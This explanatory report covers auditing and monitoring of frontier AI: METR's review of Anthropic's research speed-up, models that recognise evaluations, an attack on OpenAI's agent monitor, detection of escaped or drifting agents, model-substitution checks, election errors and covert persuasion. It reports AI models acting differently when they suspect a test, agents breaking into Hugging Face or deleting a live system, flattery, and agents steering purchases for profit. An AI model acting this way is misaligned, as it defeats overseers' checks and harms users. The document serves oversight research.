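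Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could support the explanation that one strong model, Mythos, was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. That explanation no longer fits when the unreleased models are added. A milder version, with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper trend afterwards, might still fit. When dprkay allowed for both, a speed-up of 1.63 matched the data quite well.

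### What else could explain the speed-up

Faster progress doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. Developers keep buying more computing power, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Hiring is harder to rule out, since one researcher at Anthropic told METR that it was probably the biggest factor.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, gives another rival explanation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The speed-up that METR measured could therefore come from the same advance in training, reaching Anthropic a year later. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants of 2024 weren't good enough.

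METR's view is partly compatible with this. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. More models would help settle the matter. If a new training method caused the speed-up, Anthropic's models should keep improving at the new rate, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising.

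METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the speed-up is 1.9-fold, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The 80% estimate is the weakest of METR's main figures. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

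Staff opinion can mislead. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, partly because people had voted with hardly any thought. Even if the figure were right, the speed-up for the company could be much smaller. Suppose half of a project's time goes to hands-on work and half to waiting for training runs. If AI makes the hands-on half 12 times faster, the project takes 54% as long as before, which makes it about 1.85 times faster.

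### What METR could not test or publish

The evidence Anthropic redacted included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's spring report on four companies, where METR said that, except where noted, nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

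Bot Mutiny reports that METR was going to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part of the review midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been innocent, but readers know about the change only because METR disclosed the original plan. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how it allocates computing power and says that embedded evaluators will monitor such figures. To verify them, the evaluators will need to be able to finish their checks, which METR could not do in the autumn.

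Responding to the findings, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said other developers could use the redacted details to go faster. That's a reasonable defence of redacting a description of a training method, but it seems weaker for a forecast or a summary figure, from which a rival could learn that progress was fast but not how to achieve it.

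### The August risk report and the factor of two

METR published a second review on the same day, November 5. It covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which had a public version and a private one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) shows that outsiders at the time understood the public version to mean that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

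Anthropic wrote "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa recounts. In the private version of its report, the company put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

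The public sentence was true, because 1.97 is less than 2, so an auditor who checked only whether each sentence was accurate would have passed it. But nobody can measure the pace of research finely enough to detect a 1.5% difference. METR's later estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. A reader of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below the line, while a reader of the private version would have concluded that it might already be over it.

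METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, even though it thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. The two judgements are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and had told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing, Anthropic said it had met it. The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's reports, published five days earlier, may have influenced the wording, but the company had already been moving in that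 direction.

### What the check added

Before November, the public had Anthropic's statement that the speed-up was less than double. Afterwards it also had a second estimate that included its uncertainty, an account of the private report's contents, and data points for models it hadn't known about. Critics gained the ability to redraw METR's graph and argue with it, which they couldn't have done with a sentence in a risk report.

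Readers still have to trust METR, because they can't check whether Anthropic's records were complete, whether AI's share is near 80%, or whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. METR admitted that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important finding for anyone planning ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

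Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Full publication therefore wouldn't have ended the argument, but the ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss, because other experts might well have read the evidence differently.

It's also hard to know whether to adjust the estimate up or down to account for the company's interests, because rapid progress might alarm regulators but please investors. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the assessment came out as Anthropic prepared for its stock market debut.

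### Short tests and unproven methods

A tester can find a fault quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. Showing that few faults remain takes much longer, and outside testers rarely get the time. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. In a longer exercise described in METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors AI agents inside OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Without a retest, the public has only OpenAI's word that those vulnerabilities are fixed.

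Nobody has fully established what the tests measure, either. A benchmark is useful only if a higher score means that the model is better at something people care about, and often it doesn't mean that. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of a popular benchmark in which AI agents fix faults in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The figure of 1.9 could still be right, because a benchmark that overstates ability by the same proportion every year will give the right growth rate. But the finding does mean that doubling the rate of progress on gradeable tasks might not double it on messier work.

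Outsiders have checked one of METR's other methods more thoroughly. METR rates models by their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated these horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make individual models' horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR's numbers are therefore more reliable for the overall trend than for any particular model. This makes them harder for regulators to use, because a legal threshold usually applies to a particular model.

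Better models make the problem worse, because a benchmark can't register further improvement once a model gets nearly everything right. Anthropic's benchmarks are getting close to that point. METR researchers report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

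Results also go out of date. METR's review of the August report covered the models of July 15 and appeared 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, it would have made about 30 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate in that time. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding come with a list of the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would repeat deep reviews of slow-changing things, such as governance, at intervals, and start a new review after a major release or a serious incident. The finding about the medicines chatbot might lapse as soon as the developer changed the model or let it search the web.

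### Models that suspect a test

Testing how a model behaves relies on the model behaving the same way outside the test. For a METR research update published in November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

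A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, but if it might, a large test can provide much less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in all 1,000 runs but suspects a test in 950 of them. Only the other 50 runs are good evidence of what it does when it thinks nobody is checking, and 50 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of almost 6%.

There is some evidence that models change their behaviour depending on who seems to be asking. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the apparent user, as Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no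 longer do, so even an evaluator who can read the reasoning may miss that recognition.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would sample what models do when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that reading random conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right. Samples of real use can show whether a test was misleading, but they can't replace the test, because testers want to prevent even the first real case of a very dangerous behaviour.

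### Whether the field is ready

Because of these limits, some critics think auditing is not ready for the job that companies and governments want to give it. Krywko's article was about a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in September 2026 called on the industry to slow down and suggested that embedded evaluators confirm that companies were doing so. Chiodo called Amodei's view of what this would take "extremely naive". No standard yet defines a rigorous audit of an AI company, and Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role. METR's team at Anthropic fell far short of this.

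Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, is harsher and answers no. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Events have supported the last point, since METR could not stop Anthropic from redacting the best evidence or from dropping the check on computing power.

An audit can be useful long before it is conclusive. METR's small team had no authority and no agreed standard, but it still showed that a reassuring sentence in a public report gave the wrong impression. Waiting for mature methods is also risky. Brundage and colleagues point out that in many industries independent scrutiny began only after a major disaster. They would start now with AAL-1 audits and pilot projects and improve the methods along the way. Auditors probably can't learn to audit AI companies without auditing some. Testing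 and certifying the evaluators would also help identify the good ones.

The critics have a much better case about the particular job Amodei had in mind. Suppose the leading developers agreed to slow down from twice the old pace to one and a half times, and asked METR to confirm it. METR's main interval for Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the same method could hardly tell a company that had kept the agreement from one that had ignored it. An agreement would be easier to verify if it limited something auditors can count, such as the computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. The auditors would then need the figures that Anthropic decided not to have METR examine.

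## Monitoring systems after release

Even careful testing before release covers only a tiny part of what people will ask a system to do. The rule of three is a shortcut for the medicines chatbot calculation. If n tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) So 3,000 test conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.1%.

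OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them has one conversation a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1.2 million failures a week. The test can't rule out that many, though the true number could be far lower, or even zero. Lowering that upper limit to 1,200 a week would take three million clean conversations.

Monitoring has a big advantage over testing when failures are rare. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one conversation in a million, a test of 3,000 conversations has about a 0.3% chance of producing even one example. 1.2 billion real conversations would produce about 1,200, though somebody would still have to notice them.

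Real use also differs from testing. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that a system may perform differently in a new setting or once someone connects it to other tools, and that nobody can foresee every use.

### Where an outside monitor can look

An outside monitor needs several sources because the evidence is scattered. The company that hosts a model knows which businesses use it, and those businesses know how people use their products. People harmed by an AI system know about the harm, but may not know that AI was involved.

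| Source | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory incident reports | Serious events that the company has noticed | Events it hasn't noticed, or that fall below the legal threshold |
| Public incident databases | Failures that reach the news or a court | Harm that stays private, or that nobody traces to AI |
| Repeated testing through the public product | Changes in how the product answers | Questions the tester doesn't ask, and models used only internally |
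| Conversations that users donate | Real exchanges, in full | People who don't donate |
| Reports from business customers | What happened after the AI gave its answer | Failures the customer would rather hide |
| Whistleblowers | Internal problems and broken promises | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to report |
| Open-source detection | Public traces of AI systems acting out of control | Activity on private computers and networks |

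### Incident reports

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury, so the false tip in Philadelphia would almost certainly not have counted. The deadline also runs from when the company discovers the incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs has more time to report than one that checks them daily.

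Public databases such as the AI Incident Database accept reports from anyone, and incidents don't have to meet a legal threshold. But the databases depend on a journalist, victim or researcher connecting an incident to AI, and they can't show how common a failure is. Fifty reports about one chatbot and five about another may mean only that the first has ten times as many users.

Drug regulators have faced both problems for decades. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a one-in-four chance of producing a single case, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. In the United States, the manufacturer must pass on reports of serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days. Doctors and patients can also report directly, though many never do.

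Because so many cases go unreported, analysts often compare proportions instead of totals. The same method could work for AI. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot concern dangerous doses, compared with 50 of 5,000 reports about its rivals. The proportions are 4% and 1%. A fourfold difference is a good reason to investigate, although a burst of news coverage could also produce it. Analysts would need reports that use the same categories and name the model.

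Aviation also has useful protections for people who report safety problems. American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person responsible reports it within ten days. AI engineers who see a near miss can usually report it only to their employer.

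Reports help only if somebody acts on them. Stein and Dunlop note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow, and that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. AI is also harder to monitor than a drug, because a developer may change its model every few weeks, whereas a pill stays the same after approval. Regulators can estimate how many people take a drug from prescriptions, but usually only the company knows how many conversations its chatbot has had. Requiring companies to publish monthly totals would fix that at little cost.

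### Testing the public product every day

In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. That same year, rogue employees or bad updates changed the hidden instructions of the chatbot Grok three times. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases and proposes a cheap way for outsiders to notice such changes.

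A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word). At the lowest randomness setting, it picks the token with the highest score, so the same question usually gets the same answer. Chauvin and colleagues search for unusual inputs on which the top two tokens have almost equal scores, because even a tiny change to the model can then visibly alter the mix of answers. They tested 131 services offering 78 different models and easily found suitable inputs on most of them, typically with fewer than 1,500 requests. Monitoring with these inputs costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that relies only on the answers.

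An alarm of this kind shows that something has changed, but not whether the change was a safety fix or a mistake. An auditor could use it to decide when to repeat her full tests, which are much more expensive.

### Users, customers and staff

Users have already documented many odd incidents by posting their conversations online. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has gathered hundreds of cases from public transcripts through its Loss of Control Observatory. These posts are useful for discovering a problem, but they are a poor measure of how common it is because people mostly post what is shocking or funny.

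A panel of volunteers who donate all their conversations would give better measurements. If 2,000 volunteers donated 50,000 conversations and 25 contained dangerous medical advice, the rate in the panel would be 0.05%. The rate among all users could be quite different, because people in a crisis may be the least willing to donate and the most likely to be harmed. Volunteers may also not recognise bad advice, so the monitor has to read all the conversations, not just the ones that worried somebody.

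Business customers can see what happens after an AI system gives advice or takes an action. A hospital, for example, can compare a chatbot's advice with the patient's recovery. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent responded to a routine repair task by deleting and rebuilding a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. An outsider would have seen only that the service was down. But reporting a failure may expose a customer to a lawsuit, so a hospital may find it safer to complain privately to the developer. A contract or law could require the hospital to report serious failures to an outside body too.

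Employees are often the only source of information about models that a company uses internally, as when an OpenAI team saw an agent misusing the internet in May 2026. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. The protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also let these staff report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates. Contractors and employees in other jobs must rely on more general laws.

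Whistleblowers who are legally protected from dismissal can still face other financial threats. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant that former employees who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. Whistleblowers may also be mistaken or know only part of the story, so their reports are most useful when an auditor has the right to investigate them using the company's records.

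### Searching for AI systems out of control

Investigators who track weapons or war crimes often work from public material, such as satellite images and company records. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) ask whether similar methods could detect an AI system that has escaped human control. They interviewed 14 experts and rated 12 kinds of trace by how feasible each is to collect and how much it would reveal.

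Their scenarios include an agent that escapes and gathers resources for itself, and one that an organisation has properly installed but that drifts beyond its instructions. They consider the drifting agent more urgent because AI already has the abilities it would need. Signs of drift might appear in an organisation's budgets and purchasing records.

Transcripts from users, work far more thorough than the task requires, and sophisticated methods applied to a trivial goal all scored high on both measures. Round-the-clock activity scored low for value because it is easy to imitate.

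The infrastructure evidence is harder to get. An agent that relies on a frontier model has to contact the computers running that model whenever it needs to reason, and a small number of cloud companies own most of those computers. Bollinger and colleagues think watching this traffic is the most reliable way to detect such agents, but most of it is visible only to the cloud companies. The paper rates the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections or copies as low without a regulator's access and high with it. An agent running entirely on a private computer would leave even fewer traces.

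The paper accepts that public evidence can't be used to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. When it was published in June 2026, there was also no confirmed case on which to test its methods. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so researchers now have a real incident to learn from. Hugging Face itself caught the intrusion, which suggests that public traces will work best alongside reports from the organisations under attack.

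### Is it still the same model?

An audit finding is of little use to customers who get a different model from the one audited. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists some possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely, a model from another family, or a version with extra training. Some resellers do substitute models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that advertised OpenAI's GPT-5 at the official price while its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

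An outsider can look for a swap by asking the same question many times. Suppose the examined model answers "blue" 60% of the time when someone asks it to pick a colour, and a cheaper model does so 50% of the time. The number of queries needed for each model is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.6 and 0.5. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are the same, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference when they differ by this much. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 queries to each model.

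The number of queries needed depends most on the difference between the models, because the formula squares it. Telling 60% from 55% takes about 1,530 queries to each. A dishonest provider can exploit this by swapping only some replies. If it uses the cheaper model for one request in ten, the rate of "blue" falls only from 60% to 59%, and the auditor needs about 38,000 queries to each. She also has to allow for repeated testing, since a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an honest provider about 18 times a year.

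Better questions make the test much cheaper. When asked for a random number or letter, models give some answers more often than others, and these answers vary a lot between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines five such questions in a test that needs 250 requests and costs less than five US cents. The test detected most complete swaps among 16 models.

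This test compares the suspect service with one that the auditor trusts, such as the developer's own. If the developer is the suspect, the auditor could instead use answers she recorded when she examined the model. But the test can raise an alarm even if the provider has only changed a setting or added hidden instructions. A provider that recognises the test questions can also send them to the genuine model and give everyone else a cheaper one.

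TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) uses ordinary questions to detect when a service answers some requests with a different model. The auditor runs the genuine model on her own computers and measures how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. A changed setting makes the whole batch more or less surprising, while a swapped reply stands out individually. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% swap in 13 of 16 trials. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. However, it almost never detected the swap in one trial where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. The auditor also needs the model's weights, which developers of closed models rarely share.

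With some cooperation from the provider, a checker can examine more than the model's output text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider supplies a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations and the checker compares it with her own run. This would suit an embedded evaluator who can run the model, but not an ordinary customer.

### Proving which model answered

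A cryptographic proof can identify a model without giving the checker its weights. Participants in a workshop described in FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that proving which version is running was feasible with current methods. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains the purpose, which is to let a provider commit to one model and then prove that each reply came from it. The steps are:

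1. The provider runs a calculation on the model's weights and publishes the result, called a commitment. It works like a fingerprint, so the provider can't change the weights later and still match it.
2. A user sends a question and receives a reply.
3. The provider produces a proof that the committed weights lead to that reply.
4. Anyone with the commitment, the question, the reply and the proof can check that they fit together. The proof reveals nothing about the weights.

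As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best such proofs at thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the normal computing time. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve averages about nine seconds. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

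Proving every reply would still be far too expensive for a popular chatbot. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that a commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. A service with 1.2 billion conversations a week would use up one commitment in a little over two hours.

Random checks are more realistic. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7% to 9.5% to the computing bill. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies, an auditor who demanded proofs for 50 random replies would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one from the cheaper model. This works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which replies the auditor will pick, and if replies from the cheaper model fail the check.

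FlashProve can't yet guarantee that bad replies will fail. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, who has built a rival system, describes several gaps:

- By default the proof checks one token, and a cheaper model will often produce the same token. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard.
- The proof doesn't cover sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that makes a chatbot's replies vary.
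- If the provider cuts a reply short, the proof treats it as a complete, shorter reply.
- The proof applies to a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. On two sets of text, this version and the ordinary one disagreed about the likeliest next token 6.8% and 9.4% of the time.

The last gap could hurt honest companies, because a provider serving the ordinary version would sometimes fail the check without cheating. Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including sampling. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its whole-number model and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But it doesn't hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak enough to reveal a closed model, so it suits open models. Solberg tested it on models less than a tenth the size of Maverick.

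Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects more generally that such proofs cover a stand-in for the model customers use. Song proposes proofs about the model itself, including its hidden instructions and how much reasoning it did. The design would still not show whether information from outside tools was true, and it would tolerate some tampering.

A proof of this kind links a reply to a commitment. It doesn't show that the model is safe, and the auditor still has to confirm that the commitment came from the model she tested. The software also needs checking. Anthropic's team proved the main security properties in the proof checker Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code all match.

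### Monitoring without reading everyone's conversations

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages. A monitor that collected these conversations could leak them or have to hand them to the police, and people who knew about the monitoring might stop asking for help. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom, and compare its most extreme form to a much-criticised proposal to scan WhatsApp messages.

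A promise to delete the data isn't enough. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), the security company Dragos reported evidence in November 2026 of privacy failures at several companies that run AI models, including failures involving requests they weren't supposed to retain. A monitor that keeps its own copies creates one more place where such failures can happen.

Software could reduce the exposure by reading the conversations and showing people only the suspicious ones. But at 1.2 billion conversations a week, software that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would still send human readers 1.2 million innocent conversations every week. Screening a random sample of 100,000 would reduce that to about 100, but the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in a million conversations.

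A company could also share totals instead of conversations, as British card companies do when they send anonymised payment data to the Office for National Statistics. Small totals can still identify people, so the company might add a random number between −10 and 10 to each one. This hardly affects a total of 5,000 complaints, but the monitor could no longer tell whether a chatbot had encouraged suicide three times or not at all, and that difference matters a great deal. The monitor also has to trust the company to put each conversation in the right category.

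Sealed computing would reduce the need for that trust. Anthropic has described a design, called confidential inference, that makes users' data readable only inside servers verified as trustworthy. As with a sealed safety test, the monitor would receive only the results. She couldn't read strange conversations that fit none of her categories, which is often how people discover new kinds of failure.

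Donated conversations avoid secret surveillance, but a donor can consent only for herself. If she asked a chatbot how to help a suicidal friend, the friend has not agreed to share that information. Removing names helps, but a job, a town and an unusual illness may together still identify someone. Automatically removing personal details can also delete information that matters, such as the patient's age in a question about a dose.

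Stein and Dunlop mention arguments for monitoring use only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. An agent's record of commands usually reveals less about anyone's private life than a personal chat does, and agents caused the accidents that companies disclosed in 2026. But this restriction would leave out people who ask a chatbot about medicines at home. For them, monitors would have to rely on donated conversations, complaints and test questions from invented patients, all of which will miss some of the rarest failures.

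## Protecting the people who use AI systems

Monitoring can show that a chatbot keeps giving bad advice, but neither monitoring nor a safety audit gets users their money back. Safety audits also usually look for other problems, and a model that refuses every request for bioweapons advice can still flatter its users, mislead them, or steer them towards whatever earns its deployer the most.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so flattering that it praised terrible ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said that the update had done well in its tests and that people in a small trial had seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to decide on a release had measured flattery.

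### Harms that users can and can't see

Users notice a harm most easily when they have something to compare it with. If a shopping assistant charges a customer twice, she can see it on her bank statement. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline will also find out, but perhaps too late to register. Flattery is harder to spot because it's pleasant, and a person who hears that her business plan is brilliant has little reason to complain.

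Some harms are nearly impossible for the user to see. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopper who asks an AI agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with the seller. The shopper gets the item within her budget and never learns about the lower price. Even if she did, she would be unlikely to sue over $25, although a million such purchases would cost shoppers an extra $25 million.

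There is some evidence that advertising has this effect. Groundwork Collaborative's *Lindsay Owens Asks “How Do We Stop AI Agents…”* reports that researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton found advertising made AI agents more likely to suggest expensive products and risky ones such as payday loans. Groundwork campaigns against corporate pricing practices, so it has a reason to stress the worst findings.

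A complaints office can deal with the double charge. The $25 needs somebody who can compare many purchases, or at least see both offers.

### Seven chatbots and the 2026 midterms

A test before the US elections of November 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn from the public product alone. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had a consultancy, Dewey Digital, put questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The testers copied the wording of popular Google searches to resemble what voters type. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

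In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were out of date or misstated a fact. Many errors were harmless, but 5.9% of all answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Other outsiders found similar problems. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 12% of answers to its general questions in English could have seriously misled voters, and that Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The two groups asked different questions, so the 5.9% and 12% figures are not directly comparable. The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides, using addresses in every American county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan,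 2026) reports that ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri when the state didn't have one.

The companies had tried to prevent such errors. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a partnership with Democracy Works to show users reliable information about registration and polling places. Anthropic had its own partnership, but Schaul and Duncan found that the partnerships did not prevent significant errors.

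A voter who asks a chatbot for the deadline doesn't already know it, so she can't spot a wrong answer, but a tester with the official dates can. Because products differ widely, publishing the test results would also let voters reduce their risk by switching to a more accurate one. The results have to come out well before the election, since a court can't restore a missed vote afterward.

The test also found that the AI systems left more questions unanswered in Spanish than in English, a harm that a simple error rate would not show. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the testers asked some questions in both languages. They got a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of the Spanish questions about voting, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A refusal is safer than a wrong date, but it leaves Spanish speakers with less help.

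### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Election errors are mistakes, but a company could also use its chatbot to change users' opinions on purpose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this would work. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The participants used the service for four weeks to get comfortable with it, and Velez and colleagues then divided them at random into three groups:

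- One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- A second group used the ordinary chatbot.
- A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

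| | Covert, over eight weeks | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade its users. After five weeks, only a third of them had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income, so Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, and those who did mostly got a passing remark. The estimated effect on people who had received at least one covert argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

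The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. In a side experiment about social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations had fallen to 0.101 three weeks later. But timing can't explain most of the difference. Among people whose conversations included an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

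A company that quietly adds a political instruction to its chatbot will probably change few minds. The effect was small even though the experiment made persuasion easier than usual by choosing a subject on which few Americans have firm views and by paying people to keep chatting. Velez and colleagues warn, however, that a small effect could decide a close election, and that a company that trained its model to persuade might change more minds than they did with written instructions.

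The finding is much less reassuring for shopping. The chatbot's covert political persuasion failed largely because people seldom gave it a chance to try, but someone who asks an agent to buy a dishwasher gives it a chance to influence the purchase. She also wants a recommendation, and the agent can buy what it recommends without changing her mind about anything.

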